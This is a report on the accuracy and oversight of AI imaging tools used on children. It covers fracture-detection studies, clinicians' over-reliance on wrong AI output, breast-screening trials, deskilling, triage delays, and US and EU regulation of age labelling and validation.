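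A product's name is no guide to its training data. *Detecting pediatric appendicular fractures using artificial intelligence* notes that the system in an earlier study by Duron and colleagues was trained on 60,170 X-rays of patients aged 18 or over. Ziegner and colleagues identify that system as BoneView, now one of the four programs that cover children. A hospital would need to ask which patients its version was trained on.

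Elbow fractures are particularly hard for AI tools to detect. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* tested three commercial tools on 3,013 children. Sensitivity was 88.4% to 94.7% for the forearm and lower leg, but 72.8% to 91.6% for the elbow. In Leipzig, RBFracture detected 17 of 25 subtle fractures of the radial condyle, on the outer side of the elbow. These fractures can disturb growth if a doctor misses them. The residents did not read these X-rays. A good experiment would have clinicians read X-rays of the eight missed fractures, mixed with ones the tool detected, to test whether an unmarked image leads them to overlook a serious injury.

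Results by age are sparse. RBFracture did not do significantly worse in children under 5 than in older ones, but neither Leipzig study nor the three-tool comparison included anyone under 2. Chest tools trained on adults made most of their errors in children under 2. Several of the 11 studies in the review also left out metaphyseal corner fractures, small breaks near the ends of long bones that can indicate abuse in infants.

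Even an excellent children's tool will make some errors, and its accuracy may encourage clinicians to follow them. In Leipzig, RBFracture was wrong on about 13% of examinations, and residents abandoned correct answers in about 12% of their readings of those, or 1.5% of all readings. If a better tool were wrong on only 5% of examinations and residents behaved the same way, it would mislead them in 0.6% of readings. But if they trusted it so much that they abandoned correct answers in 30% of the readings where it was wrong, they would be misled as often as before. The better tool would probably still do more good overall, because it would also correct more of their mistakes.

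### Readers outside children's hospitals

Ziegner and colleagues point out that emergency doctors without radiology training often make the first reading of a child's X-ray. In a general hospital, the radiologist who checks it later may read mostly adults' images. No study seems to have compared these doctors with paediatric radiologists on children's images where the AI was wrong, so any claim that they defer to AI more than paediatric radiologists do is an inference.

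Low confidence is the main reason to expect clinicians to rely too much on AI when reading children's images. The Leipzig residents changed their diagnoses when they were unsure, and a doctor who rarely sees a two-year-old's elbow has more reason to be unsure. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that non-radiologists depended more on AI than radiologists did and were more vulnerable to its errors. However, physicians in that experiment were about as accurate with wrong AI predictions as with no AI on the same difficult cases, so the evidence that wrong advice reduced their accuracy is weak.

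Twenty years of reading adults' X-rays may make a general radiologist, unlike a resident, confident enough to overrule a tool, whether or not that confidence is justified in a child. The radiologist might reject a false mark on a growth plate, or wrongly reject a correct one. Studies of seniority in adult imaging can't show how experience with adults affects the use of AI on children's images, because they compare people with more and less experience of the same kind of patient.

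In an abstract in *Proceedings of ICIS SGCR-WIRES 2024* (2024), Yogendra and colleagues describe a small study at a Singapore general hospital in which three radiologists and three senior trainees read 250 children's cases. One person in each group used AI, so any advantage could reflect that person's skill. Independent specialists reviewed only the cases on which readers disagreed, so a fracture that everyone missed would go undetected.

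A better experiment would have paediatric radiologists, general radiologists and emergency doctors read the same children's X-rays with and without AI, including enough cases where a real tool had failed. Each group would also read adults' X-rays with a similar share of AI errors. If wrong AI advice reduced general radiologists' accuracy more on children's X-rays than on adults', but paediatric radiologists showed no such difference, inexperience with children's X-rays would be the likely cause.

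Deffaa and colleagues expect AI to help most in emergency departments with no radiologist available. Those departments may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. By the next day, specialists in Leipzig had found the 15 wrong diagnoses made with AI. In a hospital without that check, a child with a missed fracture might go untreated until the family returned because of pain or a deformity.

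## What screening programmes, incident reports and surveys show

Specialists in Leipzig rechecked every X-ray the next day, so the hospital knew how many diagnoses made with AI were wrong. Few hospitals can do this, but breast screening programmes come close. They invite the same women back every year or two and can count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Readers missed some of these tumours, while others were not yet visible at the last screening. Screening is a good place to look for the harm that appeared in experiments with wrong advice.

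### Older computer-aided detection

The FDA approved the first CAD software for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected images. In an early clinical study described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, Freer and Ulissey reported that radiologists found 19.5% more cancers with CAD and recalled 7.7% of women for further tests, up from 6.5% without it. US public insurance began paying extra for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the programme for older Americans, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*.

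Large comparisons in ordinary US practice found no clear gain in accuracy. The largest, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres.

| Years | Comparison | Sensitivity without / with CAD | Specificity without / with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | Seven facilities before and after adopting CAD | 80.4% / 84.0% (could be chance) | 90.2% / 87.2% |
| 1998–2006 | 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD | No change | 91.9% / 91.4% |
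| 2003–2009 | 625,625 digital mammograms | 87.3% / 85.3% (could be chance) | 91.4% / 91.6% |

The biopsy rate rose by 19.7% at the seven facilities in the first row after they introduced CAD, but the number of cancers found did not change significantly.

The third comparison included 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Consistent with the experiments, they could have overlooked cancers that CAD left unmarked. But the evidence is weak because these radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been easier.

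False marks were another problem. If CAD helped a radiologist find one more cancer in every 1,000 women, it would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Radiologists who dismiss almost every mark will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

Results were better in a large British trial, where one radiologist with CAD performed about as well as two without it. But US clinics kept buying the software even after disappointing results from their own country, so wide use is poor evidence that a tool improves diagnosis. By 2016, over 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

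### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial of one of the newer tools. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to have their mammograms read in one of two ways.

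In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a tool called Transpara first scored each examination. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The tool also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so it affected both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw.

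| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial mainly tested whether AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the result is compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. AI therefore passed the test narrowly, but the trial does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

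The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds another cancer, even one that would never have caused symptoms. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, with only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have caught, and some may never have needed treatment. Harmless cancers probably don't explain the whole rise, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

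### The German programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for it. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists read it with that viewer.

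The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists saw the tag before opening the images. For the most suspicious ones, it showed a "safety net" alert with a suggested location, but only after the radiologist had read the mammogram and judged it unsuspicious. The AI could therefore influence the first reading of examinations tagged "normal", but not of the most suspicious ones.

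After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the detection rates were 6.4 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 compared with 38.4.

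The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more women with cancer in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and changed their analysis plan. A check with a made-up intervention gave an effect close to zero, as it should have, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Vara.

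Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, just over half, so they were not simply accepting them. The 1,077 alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be too strong, since the second radiologist could have flagged some of them independently. It is not yet known how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

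The "normal" tags come closer to testing for errors of omission. The software also scored the control group's mammograms without showing the result, so the examinations it classified as normal can be compared between the two groups. The next table gives the rates, calculated from the published counts.

| Examinations the software considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
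| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies before surgery, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers in these women at the control group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. The difference could be due to deference to the tag, chance, or the way radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. The rest of the table makes deference less likely. Radiologists who trusted the tag too much should have sent fewer of these women to a consensus conference, but those in the AI group sent slightly more. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias caused by the tag might even prevent needless recalls, but the unadjusted recall rates show no sign of that either.

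Radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Clearly normal mammograms are easier to read, which must explain part of the difference. The study could not measure reading times without AI, so it can't show how much the tag itself sped up reading. The task was also an extreme case of searching for something rare, since radiologists in the AI group found about one cancer per 7,700 examinations tagged normal.

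### How good results can include deference

Neither study shows which cancers a radiologist would have found without AI, because each woman had only one set of readings. Radiologists could therefore have missed some cancers by trusting the AI too much, even though the average results were good. The average hid errors of this kind in the eye-tracking experiment on chest X-rays.

A rough calculation for MASAI shows how large the hidden loss could be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in the trial scored 12.9% of the cancers detected at screening below 10. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group included 53,043 women. At the control group's detection rate, two radiologists without AI would have found about 265 cancers among these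 women, and the tool would have scored about 34 of those cancers below 10.

If the low scores reduced radiologists' detection of those 34 cancers by 32 percentage points, the same drop as in the Nottingham experiment, radiologists would miss about 11 more of them. The trial found about 74 more cancers with AI than its control rate would predict, so AI would have had to add about 85 elsewhere. That is possible, but the published rates would be the same if the loss were zero and the gain were 74. The true loss could be smaller than 11, because a score below 10 is not the same as an unmarked cancer, or larger, because only one radiologist read these examinations.

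Other ways of using AI leave less room for deference. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the tool acted as an independent reader and radiologists did not see its results during their own reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. They therefore could not dismiss a cancer because the AI had left it unmarked. Examinations that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. Conference members may still defer to the AI, but by then the independent readings are complete.

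### Why the results do not apply to children

The breast screening results from PRAIM and MASAI provide almost no evidence of how accurately AI would read a child's chest X-ray. PRAIM included women aged 50 to 69, and the median age in MASAI was about 54. Breast cancer screening has no equivalent in childhood. The screening tools look for one disease in standard views of one organ, whereas a child's chest X-ray might show pneumonia, a swallowed object, a heart defect or a normal thymus.

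Who reads the images also differs. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used AI, so the other gave an unaided opinion. In many emergency departments, one doctor reads a child's X-ray at first and may act on it before anyone else sees it, so a tool that is safe with two screening specialists could be dangerous there.

Thresholds may not transfer even between groups of adult women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service, where it detected more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it alongside routine work at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed from the earlier ones, a problem known as distribution shift, so they would have to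 reset the threshold. The shift from women to infants would presumably be much larger.

Follow-up would also be harder in children. Screening programmes have a date for each woman's next screen and can look up later cancers. A child with a missed fracture or pneumonia may recover, go to another hospital or return with symptoms that nobody connects to the first scan. Researchers would have to arrange follow-up themselves to measure missed disease in children as reliably as MASAI measured interval cancers.

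### Loss of skill

Screening studies measure how well radiologists read with AI, but routine use might also change how well they read without it. Clinicians who rarely search an image unaided may get worse at it, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from outside radiology. In a 2025 colonoscopy study, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in examinations without AI after they had begun using it routinely. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other differences between them might have contributed.

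The older CAD data from radiology show no sign of lost skill, but the evidence is limited. The 107 radiologists who used CAD for nearly all their mammograms found 89.6% of the cancers in those they read without it, slightly more than the 87.3% for all unaided readings. However, nobody had measured their performance before they started using CAD, and because CAD's marks are almost always wrong, they had little reason to stop searching for cancers themselves. A more accurate tool might damage unaided skill more because it is easier to trust.

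Deskilling could also make AI look more useful than it is. At least 108 of the 119 radiologists in PRAIM read mammograms in both groups. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, making AI's benefit look larger. Eisemann and colleagues do not test for this, and they describe the study as covering an early phase when radiologists were still getting used to the software.

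The same problem affects the earlier break-even calculation, in which readers who found 71% of cases unaided needed a tool with at least 63% sensitivity. If their unaided sensitivity fell to 60% after years of using AI, and nothing else changed, a tool with 41% sensitivity would break even. A tool with a sensitivity between 41% and 63%, which once did harm, would then seem worth keeping only because the readers had become worse at finding cases without it.

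To test for deskilling, researchers would need to have radiologists read scans without AI before and after a year of routine use, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. For children's imaging, the test should include the youngest patients, because adult-trained tools are most often wrong on their scans and radiologists most need to be able to read them unaided. Trainees may need a separate study, because someone who has always worked with AI might never learn to read without it.

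### The 2022 warning about triage

In a 2022 American College of Radiology article, Sammer, who chaired the college's working group on AI for children, warned that using AI only on adults could inadvertently harm children. She asked hospitals to check whether triage software was affecting how quickly radiologists read children's scans.

Triage software can delay a child's diagnosis without making a mistake about the child. Suppose a child with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan, and five other scans are ahead in the queue. If each takes ten minutes to read, a radiologist will open the child's scan after 50 minutes. If the software flags three adults who arrived later and moves their scans to the front, the child waits 80 minutes. Many adults flagged this way may be healthy, since most flags for a rare disease are false.

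Running the software on children could shorten the delay if it worked well on them. If it missed a child's bleed, however, other patients' scans would still be read first, and staff might now take the lack of a flag as reassurance.

Sammer based her warning on concern about these possibilities and on a few unpublished accounts. She reports no measured delay and no injured child. She writes that the effect on children's safety was not yet clear, and that nothing had been published on it for practices that used adult-trained AI on patients of all ages. The only incidents she mentions are those described earlier, in which staff misread a missing flag.

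A hospital could test the concern about delay by comparing children's waits before and after it installed the software, adjusting for changes in patient and staff numbers. It would need to look at urgent scans separately, because a 30-minute delay for a child with a brain bleed would hardly change the average for all children.

### Why a lack of incident reports proves little

Databases of device problems and published case reports could miss harm to children from AI even if it happened regularly. An error is reported only if somebody discovers that the diagnosis was wrong, suspects that the software contributed and takes the time to report it.

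Suppose a tool contributes to 100 missed findings in children in a year. Doctors later discover 50 of them, suspect the software in 10 of those and report one. The real proportions are unknown, but even if each were fairly high, most errors would go unreported.

Errors of omission are especially hard to trace. If a tool misses a fracture, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy child, whereas a wrongly marked growth plate leaves a visible box on the image. A doctor who later finds the fracture may attribute the miss to human error alone. To show that the software contributed, the hospital would need to have kept its output, and even then nobody could be sure that the first doctor would have found the fracture without the tool.

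The triage problem might never count as a device fault. If software that analyses only adults' scans correctly moves a sick adult up the queue, it has worked as its maker promised. The software did not assess the child who waits longer as a result, so a report about the device might not mention that child.

A case report can prove that a type of error happens, but not how often, because it doesn't include the scans on which the tool worked. Ten reports about a tool used on a million children would suggest a much lower error rate than ten about a tool used on a thousand. Doctors are also more likely to publish a striking failure than a routine one.

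Only systematic checking of outcomes, as in the evaluation of the sepsis program described earlier, avoids these problems. In radiology, Laborie, Naidoo and colleagues (2022), in *European Society of Paediatric Radiology Artificial Intelligence taskforce*, noted a lack of information on whether AI tools stay accurate after they go on sale.

### Surveys of people who work in children's imaging

The European taskforce grew out of an international survey of professionals in children's imaging. Most respondents were positive about AI and did not expect it to threaten their jobs. Of the 81 who were members of the European Society of Paediatric Radiology, 67 (83%) supported creating the taskforce. Many thought it very important for departments to prepare for AI, but said a lack of time, funding or guidance kept them from learning about it. Sixty-eight percent were more likely to learn about AI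 if the teaching was specifically about children.

These answers describe attitudes before most departments had much experience with the tools. The taskforce's summary does not give a response rate, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. It also gives no figures on how many respondents used AI, how often they overruled its output or whether they used adult tools on children, which is often off-label (outside the patients or purposes a device is authorised for). None of this can be inferred from favourable opinions of AI in general.

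The BoneXpert survey described earlier covered the use of a program made for children, so it doesn't show how common off-label use is.

A survey to estimate off-label use would have to ask about specific tools and the ages of the children scanned, and include general hospitals as well as children's hospitals. Respondents could still be mistaken about whether AI had analysed a scan. The staff in Sammer's anecdotes, for example, would have reported using AI on children's scans that it had never analysed, and radiologists whose worklist the software reorders in the background could report that they don't use it. The software's logs, matched to patients' ages, would show more reliably which children's scans it analysed.

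## What regulators require and what authorised devices disclose about children

Reading a child's scan with an AI tool may be off-label, depending on which patients the device's official documents cover. In the United States, most of these documents give no age, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether the use is off-label.

### How an imaging tool reaches the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. It has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most often in the middle-risk class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

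To sell a moderate-risk device, a manufacturer usually files a 510(k) notification. The FDA then decides whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, in its intended use, technology and test results. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through de novo classification instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found that 925 of 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices (97%) had come through the 510(k) route. The FDA took a median of 134 days to review 510(k) submissions, compared with 264 for de novo requests and 349 for premarket approvals.

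Equivalence to a predicate doesn't show that a tool works on children. If a company had tested its lung-nodule detector only on adults, and a rival showed that its own detector did equally well on similar scans, the FDA could clear the rival's detector for the same use even though nobody had tested either one on a child. Zapotoczny and colleagues explain that the law sets no separate standard of evidence for children's devices, and that FDA reviewers decide case by case how much evidence to require.

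A device's indications for use are the official statement of the condition and patients for which it is authorised. The manufacturer must support this statement with performance data, so a company that limits its tool to adults does not need to test it on children.

### Labels that give no age

Many companies do not say whether their AI devices are intended for children. Of the 948 devices with available indications, 565 (59.6%) had no patient age specified. Among radiology devices, the share was about 63%. Federal rules on device labels, unlike those on drug labels, contain no instructions about age. Labels that mention age are often vague, and only 22 devices had both a lower and an upper numerical age limit.

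If a tool has no stated age range, it is unclear whether using it on a child is off-label, because there is no age limit to exceed. A child's scan can also reach the tool without anyone deciding that it should, for example if a hospital sends all its chest X-rays to the software without filtering them by age.

Even when a label excludes children, US law allows doctors to use the device on them. Policywise's *Beyond the label* (2026) points out that off-label use is widespread in children's medicine because most devices and drugs lack specific authorisation for children. The audits of FDA documents count only labels, so they can't show how many children's scans these tools have analysed.

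### Looking up one device

A doctor can check a particular tool before using it on children. FDA staff and hospital radiologists describe how to find a device's indications and test data in *An FDA Guide on Indications for Use and Device Reporting* (Nelson, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Their article for the American College of Radiology, *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients* (2023), illustrates the search with an imaginary Doctor X, who has used an AI tool on adults' chest X-rays and wants to use it on children.

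1. Doctor X enters the device's name in the FDA's online 510(k) database and opens the 510(k) summary. The indications cover adults and children but give no age range.
2. The summary should also describe the supporting tests briefly, so Doctor X looks there for the ages of the patients, without success.
3. Doctor X consults the user manual, which doctors typically have to request from the manufacturer. It doesn't give the ages either.
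4. Doctor X asks the manufacturer directly. A representative replies that the youngest patient in the tests was 12.

Doctor X often sees much younger children and now knows to be more cautious with the tool's results for them. The FDA's definition of "paediatric patients" extends through age 21, so the label could use the term even if the tool was never tested on younger children. Nelson and colleagues add that patient size often affects how well X-ray devices perform more than age does, so Doctor X also asks for the size range of the patients tested.

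In this example, the decisive fact came from the company, not a public document. Another company might not answer, and a doctor with an injured child waiting has no time to search, so hospitals would need to find this information before they install a tool. They should also ask which version the company tested, because the Congressional Research Service explains that a manufacturer can change a device without a new submission if the FDA has already agreed to a plan for those changes. It also reports that an exemption from 510(k) notification had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device. New devices of an exempt type would have no 510(k) summary.

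The article puts too much trust in the label when it states that a device indicated for both adults and children "has been tested and proven to work" in both groups. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) found 22 devices labelled for children whose published validation data came only from adults. The FDA may have seen more evidence than the public summaries contain, but a doctor can't check that.

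### Why one audit counts 4% and another 17%

Zapotoczny and colleagues report that 42 AI devices (4.4%) had labels for children. Brewster and colleagues had counted 149 of 876 (17.0%). Both teams defined children as people under 18. Their lists of authorised devices largely overlap, since one ends in March 2024 and the other in June 2024.

Most of the gap comes from labels that mention children without giving an age. Zapotoczny and colleagues' count of 42 includes only devices with labels that specify ages under 18. They counted another 102 devices separately because the labels used general phrases such as "patients of all ages". The two groups total 144 devices, or 15%.

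| What counts as a label for children | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only children, no adults | 5 | 0.5% |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 of 948 | 4.4% |
| Specific ages under 22, the FDA's limit | 116 of 948 | 12% |
| Specific ages under 18, or a general phrase covering children | 144 of 948 | 15% |
| Any explicit mention of patients under 18 (Brewster and colleagues) | 149 of 876 | 17% |

Newer devices can't explain the remaining gap, because the audit with fewer devices found more labels for children. Brewster and colleagues also found 441 devices that explicitly covered children or were restricted to adults, while Zapotoczny and colleagues found only 383 that specified ages of any kind. Brewster's team worked from the FDA's approval documents and may have counted ages that appeared outside the indications statement, which was the only text Zapotoczny's team classified.

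The FDA counts anyone under 22 as paediatric, which makes devices for children seem more common than they are. Of the 116 devices that specified ages under 22, 74 were for people aged 18 or over. A company could accurately say that such a device covers paediatric patients even though its label excludes everyone under 18.

The five devices made only for children are recent. The first was Medo Aria, a hip ultrasound program that Carey describes in *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout*. It reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the first AI device on the FDA's list.

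Neither audit gives a separate figure for tools that mark or score suspected disease. Of the 723 radiology devices in the later audit, 18 (2.5%) specified ages under 18 and another 93 had a general label. More than half of the 723 belong to three groups: image processing, X-ray tomography and one type of ultrasound. A label for all ages may be reasonable for software that reduces noise in an image, but software that detects fractures needs much stronger evidence to justify it.

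### Tested on children or trained on them

Brewster and colleagues also checked what companies disclosed about the 149 devices labelled for children. Companies reported validation data that included children for only 28 devices (18.8%). They reported data from adults only for another 22, and did not make clear whether they had tested the remaining 99 on any children.

The audit concerns validation, but news coverage has often misdescribed its result as a finding about training. Becker's Hospital Review ran the headline *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train*, and Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* describes the figure as the share of devices that incorporated children's data into their algorithms. A tool trained entirely on adults could be among the 28 if its test group included a few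 teenagers, and a tool trained on thousands of children could be among the 99 if its company published no ages.

The true share of these devices tested on children is also uncertain. Only 50 of the 149 devices had clear information. Of those, 28 (56%) had been tested on children, but companies that had done such testing may have been more willing to disclose it. The share across all 149 devices could be anywhere from 18.8%, if none of the other 99 had been tested on children, to 85% (127 devices), if all of them had.

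Brewster and colleagues found 12 devices that were not labelled for use in children but whose validation sets included patients under 18. A device without such a label may therefore have been tested on children, and its test data may be worth looking up.

Prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of a study, are rarer still. HealthDay (2026) reports that a later study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 linked 2.5% to a registered prospective trial. One of the study's researchers said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that the trials had excluded children "almost universally".

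### Whether devices for children face slower reviews

Excluding premarket approvals, the FDA took a median of 162 days to review the 42 devices with specific ages under 18, and 134 days to review the others. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest that reviewers expect more evidence for children. Six of the 42 devices (14.3%) listed a registered clinical trial, compared with 2.2% of the others. *Beyond the label*, written by doctors who lead a consortium that supports developers of children's devices, describes a possible "regulatory penalty".

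The evidence for such a penalty is weak. The difference in review times is barely statistically significant (P = 0.049). Reviews of devices that specify adult ages took a median of 158 days, almost as long as reviews of devices for children, although 35 devices belong to both groups. The longer reviews may therefore have more to do with the kinds of device that specify ages than with children.

The mix of specialties may also contribute to the difference in review times. Radiology devices had a median review time of 127 days, shorter than in most other fields, and they made up only 43% of the children's devices, compared with 76% of the whole list. A fairer test would compare radiology tools indicated for children with similar ones that are not.

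Even a modest delay could discourage a company if the market is small. Policywise warns that a rule requiring companies to state whether a device is for children could lead many to exclude children on the label instead of testing their devices on them.

### What published studies of commercial tools report

Results on children may also appear in journals, but regulators don't require companies to publish the evidence they submit. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients. Only 77 of the studies (14%) reported both the number of patients in a subgroup defined by sex, age or race and the product's performance in that subgroup.

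Forty studies (7%) reported both performance by age group and the number of patients in each group. Even these may have no results for children, because a study that compared adults under and over 65 would count. Another 27 gave performance by age group but not the number of patients, so readers can't tell whether a good score came from many patients or only a few.

More recent studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by subgroup, and company sponsorship made no clear difference. One researcher searched for studies and extracted the data, which could have introduced errors, but probably not enough to change the overall findings. A similar review in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, found no performance results by patient age for any of the approved products it examined.

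Walston and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much an overall result can hide. If *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is the subgroup's share of the patients with the disease, then

lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to the subgroup. For a tool with an overall sensitivity of 90%, it gives these limits for children:

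| Children's share of patients with the disease | Lowest possible sensitivity in children |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% |

If children make up 10% or less of the test patients who have a disease, the tool could miss it in every child and still detect it in 90% of those patients overall. Misses will rarely all fall in one group, but a company that reports only the overall figure hasn't ruled out this worst case.

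Reporting a separate figure for children helps only if the study includes enough of them. Walston and colleagues calculate that a tuberculosis study aiming for a sensitivity near 90%, with a margin of about five percentage points, needs at least 139 patients with the disease in each group it compares. If a tenth of the children scanned had the disease, the study would need about 1,400 children. The Freiburg study of chest X-rays included 200 diseased children, enough for an overall figure by this standard, but only two had a pneumothorax.

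### FDA guidance on subgroups and automation bias

In its 2022 guidance on testing CAD software, the FDA already asks for enough cases from important subgroups. A newer draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers AI devices in general. It includes recommendations on collecting evidence of whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups, according to a transcript by Innolitics. It also has a sample 510(k) summary with a "model card", a short description of an AI model and its performance. A card that listed patients' ages and results by age could have spared Doctor X most of the search.

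The recommendations are not binding, however, and the document was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its device guidance plans.

The FDA addresses automation bias in separate guidance, revised on 6 January 2026, which explains which decision-support programs, such as those that recommend a treatment, fall outside FDA regulation. The agency warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider time pressure and the software's level of automation when deciding whether a program is exempt.

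This has little effect on tools that read scans. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from the exemption, so these tools remain devices whatever the risk of automation bias. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, made the same point in an interview with Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The FDA uses automation bias to help decide which programs to regulate, but its January guidance doesn't set a test of how often radiologists follow a fracture detector's mistakes.

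### Age limits and human oversight in Europe

In the European Union, an AI tool that helps diagnose disease needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation, called a notified body, normally has to assess the tool first. The manufacturer must define the intended patients, and can include an age limit. One chest X-ray tool, for example, is certified for patients aged 14 and over, so using it on a ten-year-old would be off-label.

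A stated age limit is clearer than a label that gives no age, but it doesn't show how many 14-year-olds the company tested or how well the tool worked on them. Walston and colleagues note that neither a CE mark nor FDA authorisation shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients. According to Zapotoczny and colleagues, Europe has no public database comparable to the FDA's, which makes it harder to count how many tools cover children.

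The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

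Awareness may not be enough, since telling radiologists about a tool's errors did not prevent overreliance in the experiments described earlier. Article 14 sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong output. A company could also meet a duty to inform clinicians without measuring whether the information changes their decisions.

The Act also requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, given its intended purpose. This clause may do little to protect children whose doctors use an adult tool off-label, because the provider can argue that the tool's intended purpose doesn't include them.

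None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, these tools are subject to the Medical Device Regulation but not to the AI Act's duty on automation bias.

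## Proposed standards for validating AI on children

Neither US nor European law specifies how many children a company must test an imaging tool on, or how accurate the tool must be. Six radiology societies, including the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the European Society of Paediatric Radiology, made the fullest proposals in *AI implementation in pediatric radiology for patient safety* (Shelmerdine, Naidoo, Kelly and colleagues, 2025).

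### What the six societies ask for

The societies want AI tools to carry a safety rating for use in children, partly inspired by the age ratings of films and video games. The rating would show clinicians which tools need closer supervision. The societies also want companies to renew their licences periodically and report performance separately by age group, sex, ethnicity and region. If a tool doesn't work equally well for all groups, the company should name those for which it is suitable. But the societies don't say what evidence would earn a particular rating, and few companies have published the results in children needed to assign one.

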